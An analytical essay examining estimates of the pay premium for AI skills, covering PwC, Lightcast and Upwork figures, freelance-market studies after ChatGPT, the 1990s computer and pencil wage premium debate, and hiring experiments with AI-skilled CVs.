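PwC attributes the high US premium in consumer markets to specialised roles where AI skills are scarce. But most jobs in that sector are in shops, and a retailer that asks for machine learning is hiring an engineer or an analyst. If it pays shop staff $35,000 and engineers $87,500, the engineers earn 150% more, even if they would earn the same without AI skills.

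The global figures may also include pay differences between countries. In technology, the global premium is 84%, well above both the US and UK figures. Premiums may be larger in other countries. But if PwC pooled the postings, and AI postings are more common in countries where pay is generally higher, the premium would partly reflect that higher pay.

The 25% and 56% figures can't be treated as one series, because they cover different countries and almost certainly rest on different comparisons. The 56% was probably calculated by sector, since the 2026 edition gives 57% for the previous year in a series explicitly based on sectors. A comparison within occupations would probably have produced a very different number.

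The increase from 57% to 62% is probably a fairer comparison, and it means that pay in AI postings rose by about 3% relative to other postings (1.62 / 1.57). Even this small rise could have other causes, because the PwC appendix for 2026 adds China, India and Japan to the countries covered, and PwC may not have included them when it restated the earlier figure.

### The United Kingdom, from 11% to 34% in a year

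PwC's estimate of the UK pay premium for AI skills rose from 11% in *AI-exposed sectors see pay and productivity uplift* (June 2025) to 34.2% a year later in *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026). The 2026 publication said that wages for workers with AI skills had tripled. On PwC's figures, it was the premium that tripled, which is a much smaller change. If other workers earned £100, a worker with AI skills would now earn about £134, up from £111.

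Even that would require advertised pay for AI jobs to rise by 21% in a year relative to other jobs (1.342 / 1.11). New kinds of AI job could in principle have raised the average premium. PwC counted 61% more UK AI postings in 2025 than in 2024, so the increase made up about 38% of the 2025 total. If the other 62% still paid 11% more than non-AI postings, the additional 38% would have to pay 72% more than non-AI postings to bring the average premium to 34%.

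A change of method is a far more likely explanation for the UK premium's jump to 34.2%. The premium was 14% in PwC's 2024 edition, which compared postings within occupations, and 11% in the next edition, whose methodology describes the same approach. The 34.2% figure is an average across sectors. PwC seems to have switched to sector averages one edition later for the UK than for its global figure, and the headline premium jumped each time.

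The underlying data also changed between the two UK editions. PwC's 2025 analysis counted 126,000 UK postings with AI skills in 2024. The 2026 release reports an increase of 68,000, or 61%, which implies a 2024 total of only about 111,000.

The two older UK figures are roughly comparable, and they show the premium falling slightly between 2023 and 2024. Bone and colleagues, using different controls, also found a lower UK premium in 2023 than in any of the previous five years. ChatGPT became available in both countries at the same time, so if it had quickly raised the value of AI skills, the UK premium would probably have risen at least a little.

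### Lightcast's 28%

Lightcast's 2025 figure of 28% is surprisingly low for a raw premium, which should reflect every difference between AI jobs and other jobs, including occupation and location. Castaneda and colleagues also used Lightcast's US postings and found a premium of about 32% even after controlling for industry, state, education and experience. In PwC's US figures, the premium exceeds 28% in every sector shown except government. AI postings are most common in well-paid sectors such as technology and finance, so combining all sectors should make the premium larger.

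The estimates may differ in the period they cover, the list of AI skills, or whether they use the mean or the median. A few very high salaries raise the mean more than the median, and AI postings probably have more of those salaries. Lightcast may also have made an adjustment that a short press release doesn't describe. Whatever the reason, placing the 28% between PwC's 25% and 56% would not show how pay changed between those two estimates.

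Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Lightcast sells labour market data and analysis, which are more valuable to employers and colleges if skills affect pay. PwC advises companies on adopting AI, and its 2025 edition recommends AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, and mentions PwC's own product for managing them. This is no reason to think that either company miscalculated, and PwC prints its methods beside its charts. The interest is more likely to influence which number becomes the headline and how the text describes it. For example, describing the comparison as one between "two lawyers" is more persuasive than describing it as one across "everyone in the sector".

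### What could explain the rise

The US estimates from Castaneda and colleagues are the best evidence of a rise because they use the same method throughout. However, several things besides higher pay for AI skills could explain the increase of 0.06 log points.

Pay disclosure is one possible problem. Castaneda and colleagues report that 35.2% of AI postings and 35.6% of other postings state pay, but these similar shares don't rule out a problem because they cover all eight years together. AI postings are concentrated in the later years, when employers disclosed pay much more often, so they should have the higher share if they disclosed pay as often as other postings from the same year.

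Through 2022, about 0.65% of the postings that stated pay in the regression samples asked for AI skills, compared with 1% to 1.5% of all postings. Employers therefore stated pay for AI jobs only about half as often as for other jobs. After 2022, the share among postings that stated pay rose to 1.9%, much closer to the share among all postings.

Many AI jobs whose pay was previously hidden thus entered the data at about the time the premium rose. They would account for the whole increase if they made up half of the later AI postings that state pay and their premium were 0.12 log points higher than that of the rest. We have no direct evidence that the difference was that large. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, because the largest firms were the least likely to state pay before the disclosure laws.

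The mix of AI jobs also changed. Most obviously, skills for using AI spread, but this should have lowered the premium, since these skills pay less than those for building it. The change may also have been smaller than it seems. PwC's US figures imply that AI-developer jobs fell only from 12% to 11% of AI postings between 2024 and 2025. By PwC's classification, nearly nine in ten "AI specialist" jobs are therefore for people who use AI. But PwC defines developers narrowly, as Koll and colleagues found developer skills in about half of the AI postings from 2024.

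The premium could rise because AI jobs spread into new industries. Suppose AI postings pay 20% more than other postings in technology and 80% more in retail, where most other postings are for shop staff. If retail's share of AI postings grows from 10% to 25%, the average premium rises from 26% to 35%, with no change in what any job pays. Controlling for industry doesn't prevent this, because the regression still averages the pay gaps found within each industry. The larger increase at small firms and the smaller increase among remote jobs, where the comparison jobs are more alike, would both fit this explanation.

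A shift toward senior jobs may also have raised the premium. In the occupations most exposed to AI, PwC finds that the number of postings for people with up to two years' experience has stopped growing. If employers also cut back on junior AI jobs, the remaining AI jobs would pay more on average. The regressions could correct for this only in postings that list required experience, and more than half do not.

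The remaining explanation is that demand for AI skills grew faster than supply. PwC points out that scarcity alone doesn't raise wages, since experts in medieval calligraphy are scarce but not all very well paid. Demand clearly grew, but the supply-and-demand model implies that supply nearly kept pace.

Suppose that demand for workers with AI skills tripled along with the share of postings, a rise of 1.10 log points, and that the premium truly rose by 0.10 log points between 2022 and the end of 2025. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.62, as for college graduates, demand grew by only 0.16 log points more than supply, so supply grew by 0.94 log points, to about 2.6 times its initial level. If employers can replace AI-skilled workers more easily and the elasticity is 5, supply grew by 0.60 log points, to 1.8 times its initial level.

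The number of people who can use a chatbot at work could easily have grown that much in three years, but it is hard to believe that the number of competent machine learning engineers did. Employers may also have started to list skills that their applicants already had, in which case counting postings overstates the growth of both demand and supply.

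## Upwork after ChatGPT: prices of AI work and of work AI can do

Freelance platforms record what clients pay, and Upwork publishes its own figures on pay for AI work. In July 2026, Upwork (2026) reported that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't use AI in their work. A year earlier, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* (2025) put the premium at more than 40%.

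### From more than 40% to 34%

The premium may not have fallen between these two figures, because Upwork may have counted different work as AI work. The 2025 report compares freelancers doing "AI-related work" with everyone else, but doesn't explain how Upwork identified the AI group. For the 2026 figure, Upwork had a large language model classify jobs by how freelancers use AI in them, which could well bring in more design and marketing work. Suppose AI specialists earn 42% more than other freelancers, and the new method adds people who earn only 2% more and make up a fifth of the enlarged group. The premium drops to 34%, although nobody's pay has changed.

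The mix of AI work has also changed. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, found that building chatbots and machine learning models fell from 21.8% of the tasks in AI-related posts in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025, while video production and social media campaigns gained share. If video and social media work pays less than machine learning, the premium would fall even if the definition of AI work stayed the same.

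Both figures are probably raw premia, since Upwork mentions no adjustment for field or experience. Kelly Monahan, who led Upwork's research institute in 2025, said in an interview published by Axios (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025) that the gains typically went to people who already had experience in their field, such as machine learning experts who had added generative AI. The recent figures don't show that the premium has risen from the level before 2022, when freelancers earned about 23% more for AI skills, because that earlier figure was adjusted and came from different data.

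### Larger projects at nearly the same hourly rate

Chin and colleagues make the adjustments that Upwork's headline figures lack by comparing work in the same month and subcategory, such as video and animation or corporate law. They use job posts through April 2026 and count a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving something AI produced.

| AI-related work compared with other work | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
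|---|---|---|
| Budget for a fixed-price project | 70% | 52% |
| Hourly rate in the client's post | 9% | 1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | – | 41% |

Even the raw gap in hourly rates is far below 34%. The 34% is based on what freelancers earn, while the 9% uses the midpoints of the ranges that clients post before hiring. Clients may end up hiring people near the top of the range for AI work.

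The method of averaging could matter too. Say one AI contract runs for 10 hours at $30 and another for 90 hours at $60. The average rate is $45 if each contract counts equally, but $57 if each hour does. Upwork doesn't say which average it uses.

The adjusted 1.5% premium mostly describes people who use AI in other fields. Two of Upwork's subcategories, "AI & Machine Learning" and "AI Apps & Integration", consist almost entirely of AI work and therefore contribute little to the estimate, so it is weak evidence about machine learning engineers. It is close to the 1.4% premium for AI-user skills in the strictest comparison of US job postings.

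AI projects seem to have larger budgets mostly because they involve more work. With rates 1.5% higher and 41% more hours, an hourly AI contract is worth about 43% more in its first 90 days (1.015 × 1.41), not far from the 52% for fixed-price projects. If fixed-price AI projects also take 41% more hours, they pay only about 8% more per hour (1.52 / 1.41). This estimate is rough because clients may choose fixed prices for different kinds of work.

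It is less clear why the projects are larger. AI-related posts combine 3.35 tasks on average, against 3.19 in other posts, and this 5% difference can't account for 41% more hours. Chin and colleagues suggest that cheaper experimentation encourages clients to try more alternatives and refine the result further. The comparison doesn't control for who is hiring or for the freelancer's experience, so the clients could also be larger companies with bigger projects of every kind.

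### Cheap videos and expensive advice

Upwork's July 2026 figures also show pay moving in different directions within AI work. In generative AI and creative production, such as making videos with AI tools, freelancers started 90% more contracts than a year earlier, but earnings per contract fell 13%. This implies that total earnings in the field grew by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87).

Earnings rose 45% for freelancers who did more complex work with AI. In professional services where experts such as lawyers or accountants use AI, volume grew 72% and "earnings" rose 22%.

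Upwork doesn't say whether the 22% is for each contract or for the whole field. If it is for each contract, total earnings more than doubled. If it is for the field and volume means contracts, earnings per contract fell by 29% (1.22 / 1.72), more steeply than in creative production. Upwork presents the figure as a contrast to creative work, so it probably means earnings per contract. The 45% is a different measure, because a freelancer's earnings also rise with hours worked.

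If Upwork does mean earnings per contract, supply and demand can explain the split. The amount of work grew in both fields, so demand probably did too, but supply could grow much faster in creative production. A video editor can learn an AI video tool in weeks and start bidding for AI contracts, just as Flash developers quickly moved into other work. A tax lawyer may learn to use AI just as quickly, but few video editors can become tax lawyers. So where AI makes legal knowledge more productive, the gain can go to the people who have that knowledge, and competition from newcomers will not remove it soon.

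This would be complementarity, but Upwork's figures aren't enough to establish it. Complex work pays well with or without AI, and Upwork gives no comparable growth figure for complex work done without it. Upwork also doesn't report whether the 45% is based on the same freelancers from one year to the next.

The fall in average pay per contract in creative production could also come from a change in the mix of contracts. If work like last year's still pays $100 per contract and the additional contracts pay about $73, the average falls to $87. Clients who would never have commissioned a video at the old price may now be buying short, cheap ones.

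Upwork's measure of demand also mixes prices with quantities. Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) report in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that demand for AI video generation and editing, measured by freelancers' earnings from US clients, grew 329% in 2025. If earnings per contract fell 13% in this work too, the number of contracts grew almost fivefold (4.29 / 0.87 = 4.9).

### When the job takes less time

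Prices per hour and per job can move in opposite directions when AI makes a job faster. Suppose a designer charges $30 an hour and takes 10 hours to make a logo, so the client pays $300. With AI the logo takes 4 hours, and the designer raises the rate to $50. The hourly rate rises by 67%, but the price of the logo falls by a third, to $200. The designer earns more overall only by making more than $100 in the six hours saved.

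Earnings per contract can also fall while hourly pay rises. If AI cuts the time needed to make a video by 20%, a freelancer whose price falls by 13% still earns about 9% more per hour (0.87 / 0.80). Hourly pay in creative production may therefore have risen despite the fall in earnings per contract, but the platform's records can't show whether it did for fixed-price contracts.

Clients can also do the easy part of a job themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. One developer described clients who build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer for the rest.

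Say a project used to take 70 hours of routine coding at $30 an hour and 30 hours of difficult work at $60, for a total of $3,900 and an average of $39 an hour. If the client now does the routine part with AI, the average rate rises 54% to $60, even though the rate for each kind of work hasn't changed. The client's bill falls 54% to $1,800.

Something similar may explain Upwork's 2025 finding that freelancers in jobs with a substantial amount of coding earned 11% more "for the same jobs" than in November 2022. Upwork attributes the increase to clients using coders for more demanding work, which would mean the jobs are not quite the same. US consumer prices also rose roughly 8% over that period, so the increase may be small after inflation.

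Other freelancers told Hasan that prices had fallen as the work became easier. One recalled an informal rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, and said people now charged $1 to $3. This freelancer mainly blamed inexperienced competitors, and to a lesser extent design templates and AI. Another said that clients justified lower offers with "I can do this with AI, too", a claim that can lower the price even if it is false.

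Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The interviews show how AI could lower the price of a task, but not how often it does.

### The first year after ChatGPT

Economists have better data on changes in the amount of work than on changes in prices. The first studies looked at how the much weaker AI models of 2022 and 2023 affected writing, translation and image work.

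Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, those who offered writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Image generators had almost identical effects on designers and artists. Freelancers with strong records were no better protected, and may have lost more.

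Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, so earnings per job must have fallen by about 3% (0.948 / 0.98). This could reflect lower rates or shorter jobs. Hui and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had data on hours worked for only some of the hourly jobs and none of the fixed-price ones.

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that posts on a large freelance platform for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for work that needs manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The remaining automatable jobs were more complex and offered higher pay.

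The two results are compatible if the lowest-paid jobs disappeared. For example, in a market with 50 simple jobs at $100 and 50 complex ones at $300, average pay is $200. If 21 of the simple jobs disappear, the average rises to about $227 even though no job pays more, and total pay falls by more than 10%.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, looked at narrower fields. They sorted more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by the skills clients requested. They then used GPT-4o to classify whether ChatGPT could replace the work, complement it or do neither, and used their own judgement where they disagreed with it.

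Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 25% relative to the unaffected groups, with most of the decline in jobs that clients expected to take less than three weeks. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59%, and those for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Posts in the 59 complementary groups did not change significantly on average, although those for machine learning rose by 24% and those for AI chatbots rose by 179%.

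Clients posted fewer jobs for novices in the complementary groups. Clients say they want to hire cheaply for these jobs, so a drop in their number would raise average pay in those groups too, even if experienced freelancers' rates did not change.

### Why freelancers stayed

In fields exposed to ChatGPT, work declined faster than freelancers left, unlike in Flash development. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimates that generative AI reduced the monthly value of transactions in affected work by 31.5%.

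The study attributes the slow departures to AI also making the freelancers more productive, which lets them tolerate more competition. A writer who won't work for less than $20 an hour needs $100 for an article that takes five hours, but only $40 if AI cuts the time to two. Flash developers got no such productivity gain when Apple dropped Flash. A writer may therefore stay in the market at prices that would once have driven them out, and the price of an article can fall far before hourly income does.

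*Knowledge at Wharton*, the business school's magazine, describes research by Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans and Manav Raj on 312,143 freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, more people, especially outside the United States, bid for work in software and data analysis. The magazine attributes this partly to AI tools that help newcomers with language and missing training. Experienced freelancers in these fields shifted their bids away from contracts worth more than $1,000.

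That would tend to lower pay even in fields where demand held up. But according to Chin and colleagues, a later version of the same research found that the freelancers most exposed to AI moved toward higher-value contracts. The two descriptions may refer to different groups of workers, so it is safer to conclude that freelancers changed what they bid for than that they all moved to lower-value work.

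### Whom clients hire

Siddiq and Zhang extended the evidence to March 2026 and asked whether AI has changed which freelancers clients choose. If AI lets a mediocre translator produce nearly the same text as an excellent one, clients have more reason to choose by price instead of quality, a shift economists call the commoditization of labour.

The study covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had at least one contract in 2022. It measures each field's exposure to AI by the share of tasks that a language model could help someone complete in half the time or less, at the same quality. Translation scores highest, at 0.8, and audio production scores zero. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts fell about 7% more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones.

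To study hiring, Siddiq and Zhang divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. The first three are signals of human capital, meaning a worker's skills and experience. After converting the text into numbers, they fitted a regression for each quarter that uses all four parts to predict how many contracts each freelancer gets.

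They then used Shapley values to calculate how much each part contributes to the prediction. A part's contribution depends on which others the regression already includes, so the method averages it over every order in which the parts can be added. Suppose there were only two parts, reputation and the hourly rate. If reputation comes first, it adds 0.30 to a freelancer's predicted demand and the rate adds another 0.04. If the rate comes first, it adds 0.10 and reputation adds 0.24. Reputation gets the average of its two contributions, 0.27, and the rate gets 0.07, which add up to the total of 0.34.

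After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the human capital signals fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by about 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the fall reached 10.1% and the rise reached 1.8%.

The regression predicts the number of contracts, not what they pay, so neither the 7.8% nor the 1.1% figure is a wage premium. The exposure score also describes work that AI can do rather than workers' AI skills.

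The 7.8% is not even clear evidence that clients care less about qualifications. Job titles, degrees and past contracts in a profile reveal the freelancer's field. If clients need fewer translations, a profile that reads like a translator's will predict fewer contracts in the regression, and the contribution of translators' human capital signals will fall, even if clients choose among translators exactly as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline follows mechanically from the fall in demand, but they regard its distribution across the profile as informative. That distribution may mainly show which parts of a profile identify the field.

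The contribution of price rose slightly in the main regression, and a more flexible model, which lets the weights differ between fields, gave similar results. The main regression gives the hourly rate the same weight in every field, so in that model a shift toward cheaper freelancers across all of Upwork could raise the contribution of price in translation if translators charge less than average.

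### Did the best freelancers lose their advantage?

In a second, more direct test of commoditization, Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into halves by the strength of their human capital signals before ChatGPT. The stronger half got more contracts, but this advantage shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the final year. Higher-priced freelancers' lead over cheaper ones also shrank, by 7.9% in the final year, although the effect over the whole period was not statistically significant.

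The 7.9% is a narrowing of the gap in contracts between cheaper and more expensive freelancers, which can happen while both groups lose work. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* incorrectly describes it as an increase in the contracts won by cheaper freelancers.

The gap can also narrow because of how the study measures demand. Siddiq and Zhang use the logarithm of the number of contracts plus 1, because many freelancers have no contracts in a given quarter and zero has no logarithm. Suppose demand halves for everyone, from 10 contracts to 5 for a top freelancer and from 2 to 1 for a weaker one. The measure falls by 0.61 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so the gap shrinks by 0.20 even though the top freelancer still gets five times as many contracts. Demand fell most in exposed fields, so some of the narrowing there is probably an artefact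 of the measure.

Siddiq and Zhang checked their results by randomly reassigning the exposure scores among 102 subcategories 2,000 times. For the final year, 17% of the reassignments produced a change in the gap between strong and weak freelancers at least as large as the one estimated with the real scores. For the gap between expensive and cheap freelancers, the figure was 12%. Only 0.5% of the reassignments narrowed both gaps by as much as the real scores did, which is better evidence of a change than either result alone. The measurement problem could still explain part of the narrowing in both gaps.

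The exposure scores measure what a language model can do with text, so graphic design scores zero, although Hui and colleagues found that image generators reduced designers' earnings. Software development scores only 0.053, but coding agents have arrived since the scores were made. The supposedly unexposed comparison group therefore includes freelancers whose work AI also affected, which probably makes the estimated effects too small.

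Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026. Their data leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts by then, who may well have lost the most work. People who joined after 2022 are also missing. If clients turned to cheap newcomers who used AI, the data would show that established freelancers lost work but not who gained it.

The hourly rates come from the same snapshot. They have a correlation of 0.85 with the rates freelancers earned before ChatGPT, and each freelancer's rate varied much less over time than rates varied between freelancers. Both findings support using the rates to rank freelancers. But if every translator had cut their rate by 20% since 2022, the ranking among translators would be the same, and the study would not show the cut.

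## Does the skill cause the pay? A hiring experiment and the computer wage dispute

Most estimates of the AI premium can't separate the value of the skill from the ability of the people who learn it. Economists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they argued about why people who used a computer at work earned more, and they never fully settled it.

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1993) found that US workers who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who did not. According to his 1991 working paper of the same title, the data come from US household surveys of October 1984 and October 1989. Over those five years, the share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from about 25% to 37%.

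| Controls | Premium in 1984 | Premium in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 38% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and similar traits | 19% | 21% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 15% | 18% |
| The same, with 44 occupations instead of 8 | 11% | 14% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 9% | 11% |

The computer wage premium shrinks as the comparison narrows, much as the AI premium does in job postings. Krueger was unsure that the estimates from narrower comparisons were better, because computer skills may get someone into a better-paid occupation.

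### Krueger's tests for ability

Krueger tested in several ways whether computer users were simply better workers, including by comparing computer use at work and at home. In 1989, people who used a computer only at work earned about 19% more than people who used none, while those who used one only at home earned about 7% more. If the premium came from the traits that lead people to use computers, the two figures should have been about the same. But employers may give computers to the workers who are most reliable or next in line for promotion, and owning a computer at home is weak evidence of either.

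Krueger also examined about 4,700 young workers who had left education after high school. Their premium was about 0.11 log points, and it stayed there when he controlled for school grades, parents' education and a test of reading and mathematics. This is weaker evidence against ability as the explanation than it looks. Workers with higher test scores did not earn more in this sample (if anything, they earned slightly less), so controlling for the scores could hardly have reduced the premium.

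The evidence on secretaries is more convincing. Secretaries who used computers earned 6% more than other secretaries in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. Krueger also surveyed temporary employment agencies in four cities. They put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them, a gap of 40%. These figures are only what the agencies reported, but 62% of the agencies trained people before placing them, and nearly all of those agencies paid for the training themselves. They would be unlikely to do this if their clients did not pay more for the skill.

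Krueger also argued that if the premium came from ability, it should have fallen between 1984 and 1989, because the new computer users were presumably less exceptional than the early ones. This doesn't follow. Suppose four workers earn $10, $10, $18 and $20 an hour. If only the $20 worker uses a computer, that worker earns 58% more than the average non-user. If the $18 worker starts using one too, and nobody's pay changes, the gap in average pay rises to 90%, because the remaining non-users are the two lowest paid.

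Krueger found that, of all the things people did with computers at work, email was associated with the largest pay premium. Krueger attributed this to senior executives often using email, an early sign that the premium might not be caused by computer skill.

### Pencils, telephones and sitting down

In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke (1997) ran similar regressions on three large German surveys, which also asked about other tools. They found a computer premium very similar to the American one, but also large premia for using a calculator, a telephone, or a pen or pencil, and for working while sitting down.

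Nearly everyone can use a pencil, so employers can't be paying extra for pencil skills. People who used pencils at work must have had better jobs or more ability, in ways that the control variables missed. This kind of regression can therefore produce a large premium for a tool even if skill in using it is worth nothing.

Computer skills could have raised pay even though pencils also carried a premium. Suppose office workers earn 12% more than similar workers elsewhere and computer skills add another 5%. The regression might then give a premium of 12% for pencils and nearly 18% for computers. We can't find the value of computer skills by subtracting one premium from the other, because pencils and computers are not used in exactly the same jobs. When DiNardo and Pischke put all the tools into one regression, the computer premium shrank but did not vanish, and it grew from one survey to the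 next while some of the other tools' premiums fell.

Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the exercise with the next German survey, from 1998–99. These are the premia, converted from log points:

| Controls | Computer | Pencil |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6% |
| Education, experience and other personal traits | 20% | 3% |
| The same, plus the tasks a person does at work | 13% | 2%, not significant |
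| The same, plus company, state and 77 occupations | 8% | 1%, not significant |

The computer premium remained even though the pencil premium had almost disappeared. Spitz-Oener suggests that computers, unlike pencils, had moved their users toward analysis and dealing with people, which employers reward.

This supports the computer premium, but less than it seems to. In 1979, pencil users and computer users were both mostly office workers, technicians and sales clerks. By 1999, typical pencil users included mechanics, electricians and nurses, so using a pencil no longer indicated an office job, while using a computer still did. That change alone would have eliminated the pencil premium, whatever computer skills were worth. The 8% computer premium that remains among people in the same occupation, with similar tasks and employers, is harder to explain away.

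The dispute was also about inequality. Krueger estimated that the spread of computers explained a third to a half of the rise in the return to education in the 1980s. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later reply from the Levy Economics Institute, argues that estimates of the return to computer use are too high and that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s. Krueger's own figures show that fewer than one workplace in ten had a personal computer in 1984.

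But a technology can change pay without anyone earning a premium for knowing how to use it. Spitz-Oener cites this as the economist Kevin Lang's main objection to the pencil argument. If computers make good judgement more valuable, people with good judgement earn more because of computers, even if anyone can learn to type commands. AI could likewise raise the pay of good lawyers even if they earned no premium for knowing how to use ChatGPT.

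In the US job postings studied by Koll and colleagues, new IT skills in general carried about the same premium as skills for building AI. This comparison resembles the pencil test for computers, but it casts less doubt on the AI premium because new IT skills are useful and take time to learn. It still suggests that much of the AI premium is a premium for technical work.

### Workers who start or stop using a computer

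One way to control for ability is to follow the same people over time, since traits that never change can't explain a change in pay. Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz did this for France, and Bell for the United Kingdom. Their results differed, and Spitz-Oener doubts that the method can settle the question.

The method works only if the market's reward for ability stays the same. Pay gaps had widened in Britain since the early 1980s but not in France. If an able British worker's pay advantage over others grows from 20% to 26%, that worker gets a relative raise of 5%. If the worker also got a computer in the same period, the method attributes the raise to the computer.

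Another error lowers the estimate, which comes from both people who start using a computer and people who stop. Employers rarely cut anyone's pay. If starting brings a 6% raise, stopping brings no cut, and equal numbers do each, the method gives about 3%.

In Spitz-Oener's regressions, the estimated wage gain from using a computer was 0.138 log points for the people who used one but 0.120 for workers on average, so those without computers would have gained less. If AI skills work the same way, even an accurately measured premium among people who have them would overstate what others could gain by learning them.

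### Invented candidates, real recruiters

Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, avoided the problem of ability by using fictional workers. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, write CVs for office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers. They then showed the CVs in pairs to people with hiring experience and asked which candidate they would rather invite to an interview.

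One CV in each pair never mentioned AI. The other was randomly assigned one of five versions: no AI skill, a self-reported skill, a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a certificate from a technology company such as IBM, or a short university credential. The skills suited the job, with automated reporting for office assistants, image generators such as Midjourney for designers, and machine learning tools such as PyTorch for engineers.

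The experiment ran in August and September 2025 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The 1,725 recruiters who took part made 22,195 choices. Of these recruiters, 921 were in the United Kingdom and 729 in the United States. The other 75 were presumably in Germany, which the abstract also mentions.

If recruiters didn't care about AI skills, they would choose a candidate who had them over an otherwise equal one half the time. Overall, AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Software engineers gained the most. Recruiters chose them about 60% of the time with a self-reported skill and 72% with a LinkedIn certificate. They chose office assistants with AI skills about 55% to 60% of the time. For graphic designers, a self-reported skill made almost no difference, but certificates raised the rate to up to 62%.

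Recruiters' comments fit the weaker result for designers. Among recruiters who mentioned AI when explaining their choices, 44% of those for design jobs were negative about it, compared with 22% of those for software jobs.

These percentages are easy to misread. One of the researchers wrote in a World Economic Forum summary that AI skills make candidates "8–15% more likely" to get an interview, but those figures are percentage points. A rise from 50% to 58%, for example, makes an invitation 16% more likely. The 72% is how often recruiters chose the engineer with the AI certificate when they had to pick one of two near-identical engineers, not an engineer's chance of getting an interview. A forced choice can make a small preference look large, because a recruiter who cares only slightly about AI can still choose the certified engineer every time.

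When two candidates were otherwise equal, the one with the AI skill had one more skill on the CV than the rival, so the results for these pairs partly measure the value of an extra skill of any kind. Stephany and colleagues gave some rivals another certificate, for example in project management, but only in pairs where the AI candidate was older, less educated or a woman competing with a man. The job descriptions may also have helped the AI candidates. They never mentioned AI, but the one for software engineers asked for the ability to learn "new and emerging technologies".

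### Older and less educated candidates

In other pairs, the candidate with the AI skill was older than the rival (about 60 versus about 32) or had less formal education. Without an AI skill, the older candidate won only 30% of comparisons for design jobs, 35% for office jobs and 38% for software jobs.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of an invitation were with each kind of AI skill, calculated from the coefficients Stephany and colleagues report. The odds are the chance of winning a comparison divided by the chance of losing it.

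| Candidate | Self-reported | LinkedIn certificate | Company certificate | University certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software engineer | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Older graphic designer | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Older office assistant | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Less educated software engineer | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Less educated graphic designer | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Less educated office assistant | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

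A university certificate raises an older office assistant's chance from 35% to about 51%, which offsets the whole age penalty. It raises an older designer's chance from 30% to only about 40%.

Stephany and colleagues go too far in concluding that AI skills can neutralise ageism, because the younger candidate in these pairs never had an AI skill. An older candidate with the skill did as well as a younger one without it, but would presumably do worse if both had it. The measured age penalty may also be too large, because the older office assistants had about as many years of relevant experience as the younger ones, and a recruiter might well wonder what a 60-year-old with three to five years' experience had been doing before.

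They also emphasise that a university certificate helped less educated office assistants most, by up to 25 percentage points. But a self-reported skill helped these assistants almost as much, and the difference is well within the margin of error. For older software engineers, a self-reported skill worked better than any certificate. These results give little reason to pay for a course just to have the certificate.

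### The same question with real employers

Recruiters may behave differently when filling a real vacancy than when choosing a candidate in a survey, where the choice has no consequences. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, tested this by sending 1,185 invented applications to real UK vacancies in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Half of the applications listed AI qualifications. The jobs were mainly entry-level, in fields such as finance, marketing and logistics, and the advertisements had not asked for AI skills.

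About 8.8% of the applications with AI qualifications led to an interview invitation, compared with 7.3% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Marketing and engineering employers seemed to favor AI qualifications. In engineering, 10 of 100 applications with them led to an invitation, compared with 4 of 100 without. In IT, applications with AI qualifications led to fewer invitations, 5 compared with 10. With numbers this small and six fields, a couple of large gaps could easily arise by chance.

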